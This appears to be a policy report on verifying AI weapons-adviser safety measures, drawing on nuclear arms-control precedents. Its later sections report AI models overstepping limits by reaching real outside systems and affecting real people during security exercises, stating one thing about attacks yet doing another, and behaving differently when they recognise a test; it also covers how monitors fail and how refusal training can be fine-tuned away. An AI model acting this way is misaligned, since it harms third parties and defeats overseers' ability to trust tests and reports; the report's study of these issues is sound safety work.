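| Is the measure present? | Does not arise for banned systems; nobody asks about permitted ones | The project's joint staff can look for themselves |
| Does it work? | A count of operations replaces the test | As hard as before, but rivals can study the same model together |
| Is the tested system the one in use? | Becomes a question of whether chips do the work their owners declare | Returns if the project supplies models to armed forces |
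| Does the measure survive updates? | Inspectors see large retraining runs but not small ones | The project controls its own updates, but not changes to copies it has supplied |
| Are there undeclared systems without it? | Remains, as a search for hidden chips and training | Remains, though any national project is a violation in itself |

The last question is the hardest in both columns, and it becomes more important. A state that evades a rule about locks has an unsafe adviser, but one that evades a limit or a monopoly may end up with the most powerful AI in the world if everyone else has stopped development. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that a single violation of this kind might make later retaliation impossible. Under a monopoly, inspectors would at least not have to argue about what a hidden facility is for.

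### Sovereignty and concentrated power

Both proposals require states to give up more than a rule about safety measures would. Under the draft agreement, a state that withdraws must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. If it then works towards superintelligence, other states may sabotage or bomb its facilities, and the parties agree in advance not to retaliate if these attacks are measured. The United States and China would each have a veto over the rules, but most other countries would not.

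Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse. They estimate that between one and ten people might control a superintelligence if a private company builds it and it obeys its owners. They also argue that a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the drawbacks, though this will persuade only governments that accept that probability. They acknowledge that the political will does not exist today.

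A monopoly concentrates power even further. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that the international body might seize power itself, or that a group of states might capture it and exclude the rest. Poorer countries would have particular reason to distrust it. One remedy is to require cryptographic keys from several major powers to start any training run. Another is to build the data centres where any major power could destroy them. They also suggest that the body might lack the physical means to dominate anyone, like a scientific agency that had a warhead but no missile. This seems less reassuring for AI, since a sufficiently capable system could attack through computer networks.

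### Thresholds that go out of date

Better methods keep reducing the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. Scher and colleagues put the historical rate at a factor of three a year. After *n* years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take

10²⁴ / 3ⁿ

The compute needed to match a model at the upper threshold falls to 10²² operations after about 4.2 years. A developer could then match that model without telling anybody. Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed sevenfold by itself.

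The draft therefore lets the technical body lower the thresholds, subject to the council's veto, and bans research that would make training much more efficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. In a talk on an earlier version, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) nevertheless called verification of the research ban one of the plan's weak points. Verification would be weakest for military researchers, because their governments would be especially reluctant to let a rival interview them. Lower thresholds would also extend inspections to smaller clusters, which are the hardest to find.

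Emery-Xu and colleagues worry that a cap would hold back the leader and let others catch up, which could leave many competitors close to a dangerous advance and tempted to cheat. A monopoly would avoid this if its lead were large enough. But they concede that a lead would not be enough if even modest AI can help someone build a biological weapon, in which case the world would need broad verification anyway.

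### Systems already in military use

Neither proposal does much about a weapons adviser that is already in service. The draft agreement generally lets states keep running existing models, and it does not require a lock, a log or refusal training. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model of about a trillion weights if each takes one byte. A command post could therefore run a large adviser on a cluster small enough to escape monitoring. Its engineers could also remove the refusal training by fine-tuning the model, without reaching the reporting threshold.

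Scher and colleagues left this gap deliberately. They aim to prevent superintelligence, and they argue that controlling the use of existing models would require more invasive measures than controlling training. When they wrote, the models of 2025 did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. They accept that if a model can do that, an agreement would have to control its use as well as the training of new models. The argument for leaving existing models alone is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories.

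A monopoly that covered only the most advanced AI would have a similar gap. An older national model could still advise on the release of weapons, and the international body would have no reason to inspect it. If the body supplied a newer model instead, it could check the refusal training before delivery. But the lock would be in the command post, and confirming that it worked would take an inspector or one of the remote methods described earlier.

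The draft agreement's suggested path towards a full treaty comes somewhat closer to addressing the problem. In its second stage, the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports on their "high-consequence AI systems", covering each system's purpose, abilities and hardware but not its weights or algorithms. Each country might learn from such a report that the other has an AI weapons adviser and what it is for, but would still have to take the other's word that safety measures are built into it.

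## Whether arms control offers a precedent

What rivals have accepted before partly determines whether they could do more than take each other's word about safety measures. A full precedent would be a state letting a rival, or inspectors the rival trusted, confirm that a safety function inside a secret weapon worked. The United States never tried this with the coded locks it described to Moscow. But inspectors have come close to other secret weapons, and researchers have built instruments that would let them come closer.

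### What the superpowers let each other see

Early negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how little access the superpowers once accepted. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections after the United States suggested 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". By February 1963 the United States had lowered its request to seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was again talking of two or three. The US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that American officials disagreed among themselves about the right number.

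These inspectors would have visited the sites of suspicious tremors to find out whether an explosion had caused them, without examining any weapon. Even so, the two sides never agreed on how many inspections to allow. They left underground tests out of the 1963 treaty, and the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that this removed the need for inspections. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. Proposals to limit computing power instead of certifying safety measures also change the rule to suit what outsiders can check.

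The superpowers first accepted regular inspections of each other's missiles in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. A Soviet plant at Votkinsk had made both the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and the SS-25, which it permitted. Both missiles travelled on trucks, and the SS-25 was slightly larger, so American officials worried that the Soviets might hide an SS-20 inside an SS-25 (The Moscow Times, 2012). American inspectors watched the plant's gates for years, and Soviet inspectors watched an American plant at Magna, Utah.

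At missile bases, inspectors could hold a neutron detector against a closed launch canister. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 carried one, so the two missiles gave different readings. Sandia Lab News, published by the American weapons laboratory that designed the detector, dates its first version to the late 1980s. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a conference paper from the same laboratory, these measurements were the treaty's only check on the nuclear parts of the weapons.

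A year later, each superpower let the other measure a nuclear explosion at its own test site. A 1974 treaty limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb, but doubts about verification had held up its ratification. In 1984 the Reagan administration said that the Soviets had "likely" broken the limit. Negotiators then agreed on a Joint Verification Experiment, in which Americans measured an explosion at Semipalatinsk and Soviet monitors measured one in Nevada (The Moscow Times, 2018). The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable, and the Americans worked out the power of the explosion from how fast this happened.

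The treaty came into force in 1990. Rivals had worked beside each other's nuclear devices, at two of the most secret places in either country, without seeing inside them. The size of an explosion can be measured from outside, but refusal training has no effect that can be measured this way, because an inspector learns about it only by choosing the right orders to give the AI system.

New START, a US-Russian treaty that took effect in 2011, brought inspectors nearer to working warheads. It limited how many warheads each side could deploy, so inspectors had to count the warheads on a missile without learning their exact shape. The procedure worked as follows:

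1. Inspectors arrived at a base at short notice, and the host told them how many warheads each missile there carried.
2. The inspectors chose a missile.
3. The host opened the front section and put covers over the warheads and anything else it wanted to hide.
4. The inspectors counted the covered objects and compared the number with the declaration.
5. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could test it with a neutron detector descended from the one used for the INF Treaty.

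Under the 1991 START treaty, a host could cover an object but then had to prove to the inspectors' satisfaction what it was or was not, according to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). Negotiators could borrow this rule for AI. A host that closed part of a command system to inspectors would have to show in some other way that no order could reach the weapon through that part.

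Inspectors can count covered warheads because each one still looks like a single object. Covers would also allow one part of a check on a two-person lock, since an inspector could count the cables leaving a covered computer and see where they went. But the inspector could not see whether the lock stops an order with only one code, because that depends on what happens under the cover.

New START's inspections, up to 18 a year, were the most intrusive checks that rivals have used on deployed nuclear weapons. They stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. The Quincy Institute, an American think tank, has urged Washington to accept a Russian offer of a one-year extension and to add verification to it.

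### Managed access and the germ-weapons protocol

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets inspectors from an international organisation enter industrial and military sites. Managed access protects the host by letting it shroud or restrict access to whatever is unrelated to compliance. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for chemicals listed in the treaty. It may also ask inspectors to choose a few buildings at random instead of searching them all. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it hid has nothing to do with chemical weapons.

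Inspectors have used the convention's routine procedures many times, including to watch states destroy their declared stocks. Challenge inspections have never been used, so nobody knows how well managed access would work at a military site that a rival suspects. Managed access also depends on the secrets and the evidence being in different places. A chemical inspector loses little when the host switches off the computers, but an inspector of an AI weapons adviser needs to examine the computers.

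The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a verification system. Between 1995 and 2001, negotiators drafted a protocol that would have added declarations, visits to laboratories and investigations of suspected violations. The negotiations collapsed after the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that the protocol would not catch a determined cheat but would expose defence research and companies' secrets.

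Biology resembles AI more closely than missiles do, because a small laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines or weapons. The American objection also matches the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. The episode supports the pessimists, but it shows only that one great power refused a particular set of inspections, which many other governments had been ready to accept.

### The Trilateral Initiative and the information barrier

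The most ambitious attempt to let international inspectors measure secret weapon parts began in September 1996. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wanted a way for the two countries to place surplus weapons material under permanent inspection. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo (2010), in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, count nearly 200 meetings over the project's six years. A state would choose which material to submit but could not later withdraw it.

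The three parties first had to decide how much to check. They could have waited until each country had melted its weapon parts into shapes that revealed nothing, but Shea (2001), who ran the IAEA's office for the project, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that this could take decades. A more demanding scheme would have confirmed that each part came from a warhead, or followed warheads from when crews removed them from their missiles, but the parties judged that too risky. They settled on accepting parts in their secret form without trying to prove that they came from a weapon.

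The IAEA could not use its usual instruments, because the raw readings from every method it considered could have revealed weapon secrets. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other states make nuclear weapons, and most IAEA member states have none. The parties therefore designed an information barrier, a device that measures a secret object and shows the inspector only the result they have agreed to share.

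Their barrier checked three properties, or attributes, of a sealed container:

1. A gamma-ray detector recorded the energies of the radiation coming out. Each form of plutonium has its own pattern, so the device could tell whether plutonium was present.
2. From the same readings, the device calculated the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. The material passed if the ratio was 0.1 or less.
3. A neutron counter measured how often neutrons arrived in bunches, which helped the device to work out the mass of plutonium. The mass had to exceed a minimum agreed for each facility.
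4. The device compared the results with the agreed limits and showed the inspector only whether the container had passed.

The second test separated weapons plutonium from the kind that power stations produce. Shea puts the share of plutonium-239 in weapons material at 93% or more. If all the rest were plutonium-240, the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 would be at most 7/93, or about 0.075, which is safely below the limit. An inspector who saw a pass would learn that the container held at least the agreed amount of weapons-grade plutonium, but not how much more it held or what shape the plutonium was in.

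The host had to be sure that the device leaked nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspector had to be sure that its readings were genuine, which they call authentication. Security officers wanted every instrument made in the country that would use it, and a "watchdog" would shut it down if anyone opened it. These measures protected the host, but building the instrument also gave the host a chance to make one that always showed a pass. The IAEA planned to test each device with samples that should pass and samples that should fail, but a device might be rigged to detect the test samples. Shea called authentication the agency's most challenging task.

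The working group's preferred remedy was for the host to build several identical copies. The IAEA would take some away to examine and seal the rest until it needed them. Suppose a host built ten and rigged five. If the IAEA picked three at random, it would have about a 92% chance of taking at least one rigged copy. It would still have to find the fault, but it could take the copy apart at its own facilities. The same method could help check the sealed chips that some AI proposals rely on.

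By 2002 the working group had found no technical obstacle to inspections and had helped draft a model agreement, but the project ended that year. The United States wanted to submit whole warhead cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls before submitting them, and Russia's representative could not get permission from Moscow to negotiate an agreement. New leaders in both countries had other priorities. In *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), a seminar report from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Shea and the former IAEA lawyer Laura Rockwood called the closure a lost opportunity. The two governments had declared the project a success and left each state to negotiate its own agreement with the IAEA, but those negotiations never took place.

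Scientists demonstrated a prototype barrier in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement could still be a basis for new agreements. The initiative is therefore a precedent for rivals designing a barrier together, but it is much weaker evidence that they would use one, because no inspector ever relied on the barrier to check a state's compliance with a treaty.

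An attribute check for AI might report only whether a model had refused more than an agreed share of forged orders. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the two sides have fixed the limits for an attribute check, the host knows exactly what kinds of cheating will pass. A check on AI would have the same weakness. Also, experts understand plutonium's physical properties well, but nobody has an agreed list of properties that make a model's refusals reliable.

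### Britain and Norway take apart a mock bomb

In 2007 Britain and Norway began to study how a country without nuclear weapons could help confirm that a nuclear power had taken a warhead apart. Cliff and Persbo's organisation, VERTIC, observed the project. The two teams designed a simple information barrier, made mostly from standard parts, and each built a copy. The device ran on a battery, tested for one kind of radioactive material, showed a green or red light and then deleted its data. The host could swap out most of the parts at the inspectors' request so that they could check the ones removed.

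The teams tested it in 2008 and 2009 in an exercise at a Norwegian nuclear site. To avoid revealing real secrets, they swapped roles. The Norwegians played "Torland", a nuclear power that had promised to dismantle its "Odin" bombs, and the British played inspectors from "Luvania", which had no nuclear weapons. The mock bomb contained radioactive cobalt instead of plutonium.

On a first visit, the inspectors toured the site and negotiated what they would be allowed to do. They asked to measure the bomb outside its container. The hosts suspected a trick and refused, and the inspectors later admitted that they had partly wanted a longer look at the bomb's shape. They tried to learn more than they needed even though this was a friendly exercise with an imaginary bomb.

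On the second visit, the hosts checked identities, took away phones and watches and handed out numbered notepads. In the exercise's story, they also made the inspectors change their clothes. The dismantling itself took place out of the inspectors' sight, so they had to control what went in and out:

1. They swept the empty workshop for radiation and guarded its entrances.
2. They used the barrier to confirm that the sealed container going in held the declared material.
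3. Technicians took the bomb apart behind closed doors.
4. The inspectors checked everything that came out. The barrier had to show a pass for the container with the bomb's core, and ordinary detectors had to find nothing in the others.
5. They swept the workshop again and followed the core, under seal, into storage.

The barrier gave the expected result all four times. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared objects had passed through the whole process, and the Norwegians were satisfied that their secrets were safe.

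Neither team could show that the bomb was genuine, because the barrier only detected the presence of cobalt. Several inspectors asked for more documents to prove that it was the declared weapon. Cliff and colleagues conclude that inspectors should start following a warhead earlier, ideally when crews remove it from its missile. An inspector of AI systems would have the same problem with a model that the host brought to a neutral data centre. A hash could show that the model had not changed on the way, but not that officers in a command post had ever used it for advice.

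The hosts also made mistakes. They had too few staff to escort everyone and at times left inspectors alone with the containers. The inspectors took all the measurements, although the agreement gave this job to the hosts. At a real weapons plant, such lapses could have exposed the information the barrier was meant to hide.

Nobody practised cheating in this exercise. In 1967, by contrast, the US government ran a trial called Field Test 34 in which some participants deliberately tampered with instruments. Cliff and colleagues put the detection rate at only 4%, though the trial's final report considered that enough to deter a cheat. A state that cheated 20 times would face about a 56% chance of exposure, since

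1 − 0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.56

This reasoning applies to a programme that has to falsify many readings, provided each attempt is independent of the others. It offers less reassurance about an AI lock, because a state that wanted to bypass the lock in a crisis might need to deceive inspectors only once.

A Norwegian review at the start of the project recommended simple and familiar equipment because inspectors would find it easier to trust. The sealed graphics chips and encrypted records that researchers propose for AI are neither simple nor familiar. A US government study of 1996-97 reached a conclusion that is easier to apply to AI. It found that warheads would be much easier to monitor at a plant used only for dismantling, away from other secret work. Governments could likewise put AI systems that need inspection in separate buildings, if commanders could accept having them there.

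### Comparing warheads without measuring them

An information barrier still collects secret data, and a hidden flaw could leak it. In 2012 Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. They developed it in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), published in *Nature*.

They explain the principle with marbles. Alice wants to convince Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If they match, the bags almost certainly held the same number, but Bob can't work out that number because he doesn't know how many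 marbles the buckets held to begin with.

For warheads, the method compares an object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. Inspectors might obtain one by choosing a missile on active duty and having its warhead removed. For the comparison, a beam of neutrons passes through an object and leaves an image on detectors behind it. The detectors contain droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them, so anyone can read them without electronics by counting the bubbles.

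1. In private, the host works out how many bubbles the image of a genuine warhead would produce in each detector. It then gives each detector enough bubbles in advance to bring the final total to an agreed number. If a genuine warhead would add 700 bubbles at one spot and the agreed total were 1,200, the host would start that detector at 500.
2. The host brings a prepared set of detectors for each object, including the reference warhead.
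3. The inspector decides at random which set goes behind which object.
4. The neutron beam adds its image to each set.
5. The inspector counts the bubbles. If the objects are all identical and the host was honest, every detector shows about 1,200, exactly as if nothing had stood in the beam.

If the warhead is genuine, the inspector sees a flat pattern that contains no information about it. A fake would make some detector totals too high or too low. The host could prepare a set of detectors to suit the fake, but the inspector chooses at random where each set goes and might put that one behind the genuine reference, which would expose the cheating. The resulting pattern could also reveal part of the warhead's design, which gives the host another reason not to cheat.

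Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, calculate the chance that a cheat escapes. With *n* objects, including one genuine reference, and a probability β that the measurement misses a mismatch, the host's best strategy succeeds with a probability of at most

1/*n* + β(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten objects and β = 0.1, this is 0.19. Repeating the test lowers it further. In the simplest case, with one reference and one suspect object, Glaser and Goldston (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

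The 2012 and 2014 results came from computer simulations, in which the method could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. Philippe and colleagues then tried it with real neutrons, using five-centimetre cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. They tested one arrangement that matched the reference and four that did not, and could distinguish objects that differed significantly. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reports a related laboratory test that also compares which isotopes two objects contain. Both methods are still experimental, and both fail if the reference object is not genuine.

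Comparing copies is easier for AI than for warheads. A hash can show in seconds that two files of weights are identical, without the neutron beam used to compare warheads. But a match proves only that a copy is the same as the reference, so somebody still has to establish that the reference is safe. If the reference warhead had a faulty safety device, every warhead with the same fault would pass. Likewise, if the reference model's refusals failed against a certain kind of forged order, every identical copy would pass.

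### Sealed reactors on submarines

Negotiators are now working on another case in which inspectors would have to verify compliance without full access to a secret military machine. The NPT bars most countries from having nuclear weapons but lets them use nuclear fuel in submarines. Under Article 14 of the standard inspection agreement, a country can arrange with the IAEA to suspend normal inspections of that fuel while it serves a permitted military purpose. The design of a naval reactor is secret, and a submarine can stay at sea for months, so the agency cannot simply visit and measure the fuel.

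Australia plans to acquire eight nuclear-powered submarines through AUKUS, its 2021 pact with Britain and the United States. It will receive the fuel in complete, welded power units, according to the Australian Embassy in Vienna. Nobody could use the fuel in a weapon without chemical processing, and Australia has no facilities for that. Britain and the United States may not transfer the fuel until Australia has an Article 14 arrangement.

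According to the embassy's *Agenda item 11* (2026), the IAEA should be able to confirm that Australia has not diverted declared nuclear material, misused declared facilities or hidden any others. An inspector could in principle do much of this by recording each sealed unit when it arrives, checking that its welds are intact and accounting for it when it leaves service. The IAEA already visits Australian sites and takes environmental samples, but the arrangement is unfinished. The three governments told the agency's board in June 2026 that talks were continuing. In September they said, in the British Foreign Office's *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners* (2026), that the text would go to the board once Australia and the agency had agreed on it.

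China objects to this procedure. It has repeatedly put AUKUS on the board's agenda, while the three partners insist that a state may negotiate its inspections with the IAEA in confidence. South Korea, which also plans nuclear-powered submarines, formally asked for Article 14 talks in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *IAEA says Korea notifies intent to consult on safeguards arrangement* (2026). On 18 November, China's ambassador told the board that all member states should decide how the agency monitors the fuel, according to Alaska Native News' *US backs IAEA authority to negotiate South Korean submarine safeguards* (2026). Rivals could have a similar dispute over AI, because a state might not trust even a neutral body's inspections of its rival without knowing what the inspectors had agreed not to look at.

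A state might treat an AI adviser on a submarine like the welded unit. Inspectors could check the computer ashore, seal it and examine the seal when the vessel returned. However, nuclear fuel cannot be copied, so an inspector who finds the unit intact knows where the material is. A crew could leave the sealed computer untouched and run a copy of the model, without its refusal training, on another machine. Engineers would also have to remove the seal whenever they updated the software. And the IAEA only has to make sure that nobody turns the fuel into a bomb, which it can do without knowing whether the reactor is safe.

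### What has no precedent

Nobody confirmed that an internal safety function worked in any of these cases. The cases differ in what inspectors checked, how close rivals got to a secret object, and whether the method was ever used outside the laboratory.

| Case | What inspectors checked, or would have | Secrecy of the object | Did rivals take part? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-ban dispute, to 1963 | Whether a tremor was a nuclear test | High at test sites, though no access to weapons | Yes, as negotiators | Treaty signed without inspections |
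| INF Treaty, from 1987 | Which missile a canister held | High; canister stayed closed | Yes | Used in a treaty |
| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | The size of an explosion | High; device stayed closed | Yes | Joint trial that helped a treaty into force |
| New START, 2011-2026 | The number of warheads on a missile; that some objects were not nuclear | Very high; warheads stayed under covers | Yes | Used in a treaty, now expired |
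| Chemical Weapons Convention | Banned chemicals and the destruction of stocks | Varied; host may shroud unrelated items | Yes, through an international body | Routine inspections used; challenge inspections never |
| Biological weapons protocol | Activities at laboratories | Varied; included defence research | Yes, as negotiators | Rejected in 2001 |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996-2002 | Presence, type and minimum mass of plutonium | Very high; barrier hid the readings | Yes, with the IAEA | Prototype only |
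| UK-Norway project | That a declared object went through dismantling | None in reality; mock bomb | No, two allies | Exercise only |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | That two objects were identical | None in reality; metal cubes | No | Simulations and laboratory tests |
| Naval reactor fuel under AUKUS | That nobody diverted the fuel | High; welded units | China objects, but does not inspect | Under negotiation |

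Rivals have let each other near their most secret weapons. For years, American and Russian inspectors stood beside each other's working missiles and counted the warheads. In 1989, American scientists measured the radiation from a nuclear-armed cruise missile on a Soviet warship in the Black Sea, with few restrictions. The Soviet authorities allowed this as a demonstration, although no treaty required it.

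Under the treaties examined here, inspectors have counted secret objects, identified them, watched states destroy them and confirmed that some were harmless, but they have not tested whether a safety device inside a secret weapon would work when needed. Rivals have never relied on an information barrier to settle whether one of them was complying with a treaty. An AI agreement would also have to deal with software that engineers may change every few weeks, whereas a warhead design can stay the same for decades.

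Specialists are still practising the simpler verification tasks. *Menzingen Verification Experiment* (2023) describes a trial that the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran in Menzingen, Switzerland, that year. Inspectors had to confirm that a storage site held no nuclear weapons, using procedures drawn partly from New START. VCDNP's *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (2026) describes an April 2026 workshop where checking warheads themselves was still the subject of a table-top exercise. If governments have yet to inspect a warhead's contents under a treaty after 60 years of study, a check on an AI weapons adviser's refusal training is unlikely to come quickly.

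### The lesson of 1987

Inspections of missile sites also lacked a precedent in 1986. The superpowers had negotiated for 40 years without opening their missile bases and factories to each other's inspectors, and Moscow had dismissed far milder proposals as espionage. Within two years, American inspectors were living beside a Soviet missile plant, so the lack of a precedent had been a poor guide to what would happen once Soviet leaders changed their minds.

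*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reports that every strong system of nuclear inspection grew out of a weaker one. The superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before they inspected long-range ones, which mattered more to them. The IAEA started with research reactors and later covered all of a country's nuclear sites. Baker, who later led the RAND working paper on AI verification, finds no known major failure in the strongest systems, although some of their predecessors failed badly. Iraq nearly built a bomb while inspectors were visiting its declared facilities, and governments then strengthened the rules.

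Baker gives, as an example of what an AI treaty might contain, a safety rule that would require developers to train large models for autonomous weapons in ways that reduce unintended behaviour. He argues that, with enough preparation, the main difficulties of verifying such rules would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. But his argument concerns training on thousands of specialised chips. An inspector might confirm that a developer carried out the required training without learning whether the model on a submarine refuses forged orders.

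The INF inspections were also easier in one respect than inspections of AI safety measures would be. The two sides were destroying the missiles they inspected most closely, so whatever a rival learned about them soon lost its value. A safety measure protects a weapon that the state intends to keep, so a rival that learned of a fault in the measure could exploit it until engineers fixed it.

In 1987 the two governments decided to allow inspections, and engineers then developed the neutron detector to suit the treaty. In the Trilateral Initiative, engineers produced an instrument that both sides' experts judged workable, yet the governments lost interest. Better tools for checking AI would make an agreement easier to carry out, but the nuclear record gives little reason to expect that they would lead to one.

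A single well-documented case could overturn the claim that internal safety checks have no precedent. Archives might show, for example, that American and Soviet engineers secretly tested the locks on each other's warheads under an agreement. The Warhead Safety and Security Exchange came close. American and Russian scientists built a monitoring system that connected to Russian warheads, but its purpose was to help Russia guard its weapons, not to check that it had kept a promise. A new case would also count. Two rivals might confirm, regularly and after each software change, that a lock on a classified launch computer still blocked unauthorised orders. That would give states considering an AI agreement a precedent for checking locks, though they would still need a separate one for refusal training.

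## Whether an inspector with access could tell that a safety measure works

Even if two rivals opened their launch computers to each other, the inspectors would still have to tell whether a safety measure works. Suppose the host of the weapons adviser withholds nothing and lets inspectors read the code, copy the weights, search the training records, question the engineers and run any test they like. The inspectors could then establish most of what matters about the two-person lock and the log, but much less about the refusal training.

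### The lock and the log

The two-person lock does only one thing, so inspectors can list the situations that matter, such as the same person entering both codes or a power cut halfway through, and try them all. If the program is short, they can also write a mathematical proof that no sequence of inputs releases an order without two valid codes, and a computer can check every step. The proof covers only the program, so inspectors would still have to confirm that the machine runs that program and that orders can't reach the weapon by another route.

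Design documents are a poor guide to such routes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Inspectors could catch such a mistake by trying to reach an outside address from the machine. The incidents also suggest that a capable adviser might attack its own lock, so the lock should run on a separate computer that accepts nothing from the adviser except the text of an order.

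Larger external measures have more places where faults can go unnoticed, but outsiders with enough access can find them. In a three-week exercise, Rein and Kaufman used OpenAI's code and interviews with its staff to find several new weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents (*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). Developers sometimes miss such faults. Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

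The log is almost as easy to examine as the lock. Inspectors can use its chain of hashes to detect rewritten entries, but not events that were never logged, so they would also send their own orders and check that the log records them. They should also check that the adviser cannot write to the log directly. Rein (2026) argues in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that developers should treat recording systems as security-critical and an AI's own account of its actions as untrusted. Current models still conceal misbehaviour rather badly, and recent incidents left plenty of evidence in the logs.

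Somebody also has to search the right records. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three of its four incidents, but the scan left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found the fourth incident in those tests and then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass flagged 9.2 million of these, about 2%, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. A weapons adviser would produce far fewer records, so inspectors might be able to read them all.

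### External measures that use another AI

The lock is easy to verify because it is simple, but other external measures may not be as simple. Developers now commonly use one AI model to monitor another's actions and the reasoning text it writes while planning them. Such a monitor could watch the weapons adviser for signs that it was acting on a forged order.

Inspectors could confirm that the monitor was running and which messages it saw, but they would find it much harder to establish how often it would miss something. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, uses "monitorability" to mean how well overseers can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Its 2026 paper, *The monitorability of frontier AI systems*, acknowledges that researchers poorly understand the limits of many monitoring techniques.

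Monitoring may also get harder as models improve. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how auditors, monitors and investigators could lose the ability to see what AI systems do. The institute has since tracked the relevant properties in models before their release. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. A treaty that accepted an AI monitor as a safety measure would therefore need evidence about each new pair of models, whereas a lock that worked with one adviser should work with the next.

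### What a test of refusals can show

The effects of refusal training lie somewhere among billions of weights that the model also uses for everything else. Inspectors therefore have no separate part to examine and have to infer the effects mainly from the model's behaviour.

Statistics can turn a clean test into a limit on the failure rate. Suppose inspectors send *n* forged orders, drawn at random from some large collection, and the model refuses every one. If its true failure rate on that collection is *f*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Inspectors can be 95% confident that *f* is no higher than the value that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly

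*f* ≈ 3/*n*

After 10,000 refusals in a row, inspectors could put the failure rate below about 0.03%, but only for orders like those they tested. An enemy would search for a forged order that works, perhaps using a stolen copy of the model. If one order in a million got through, 10,000 random tests would have only about a 1% chance of including such an order. Nobody can list every way of phrasing an order, whereas a list of the situations that a lock must handle would fit on a page.

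An inspector can't rely on asking the model what it would do. In July 2026 AISI gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that normally limit hacking were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

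Researchers at the institute then recreated the exercise in simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. An adviser's statement that it would reject a forged order is therefore weak evidence that it would.

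### Models that recognise a test

A model may also realise that it is probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If it then behaves better than it does in use, its test results will make it look safer than it is. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

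A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested may still behave as it would anywhere else. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure that Anthropic used in its own audits of Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for the earlier Opus 5. Cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how, or how much, this awareness changed the model's behavior.

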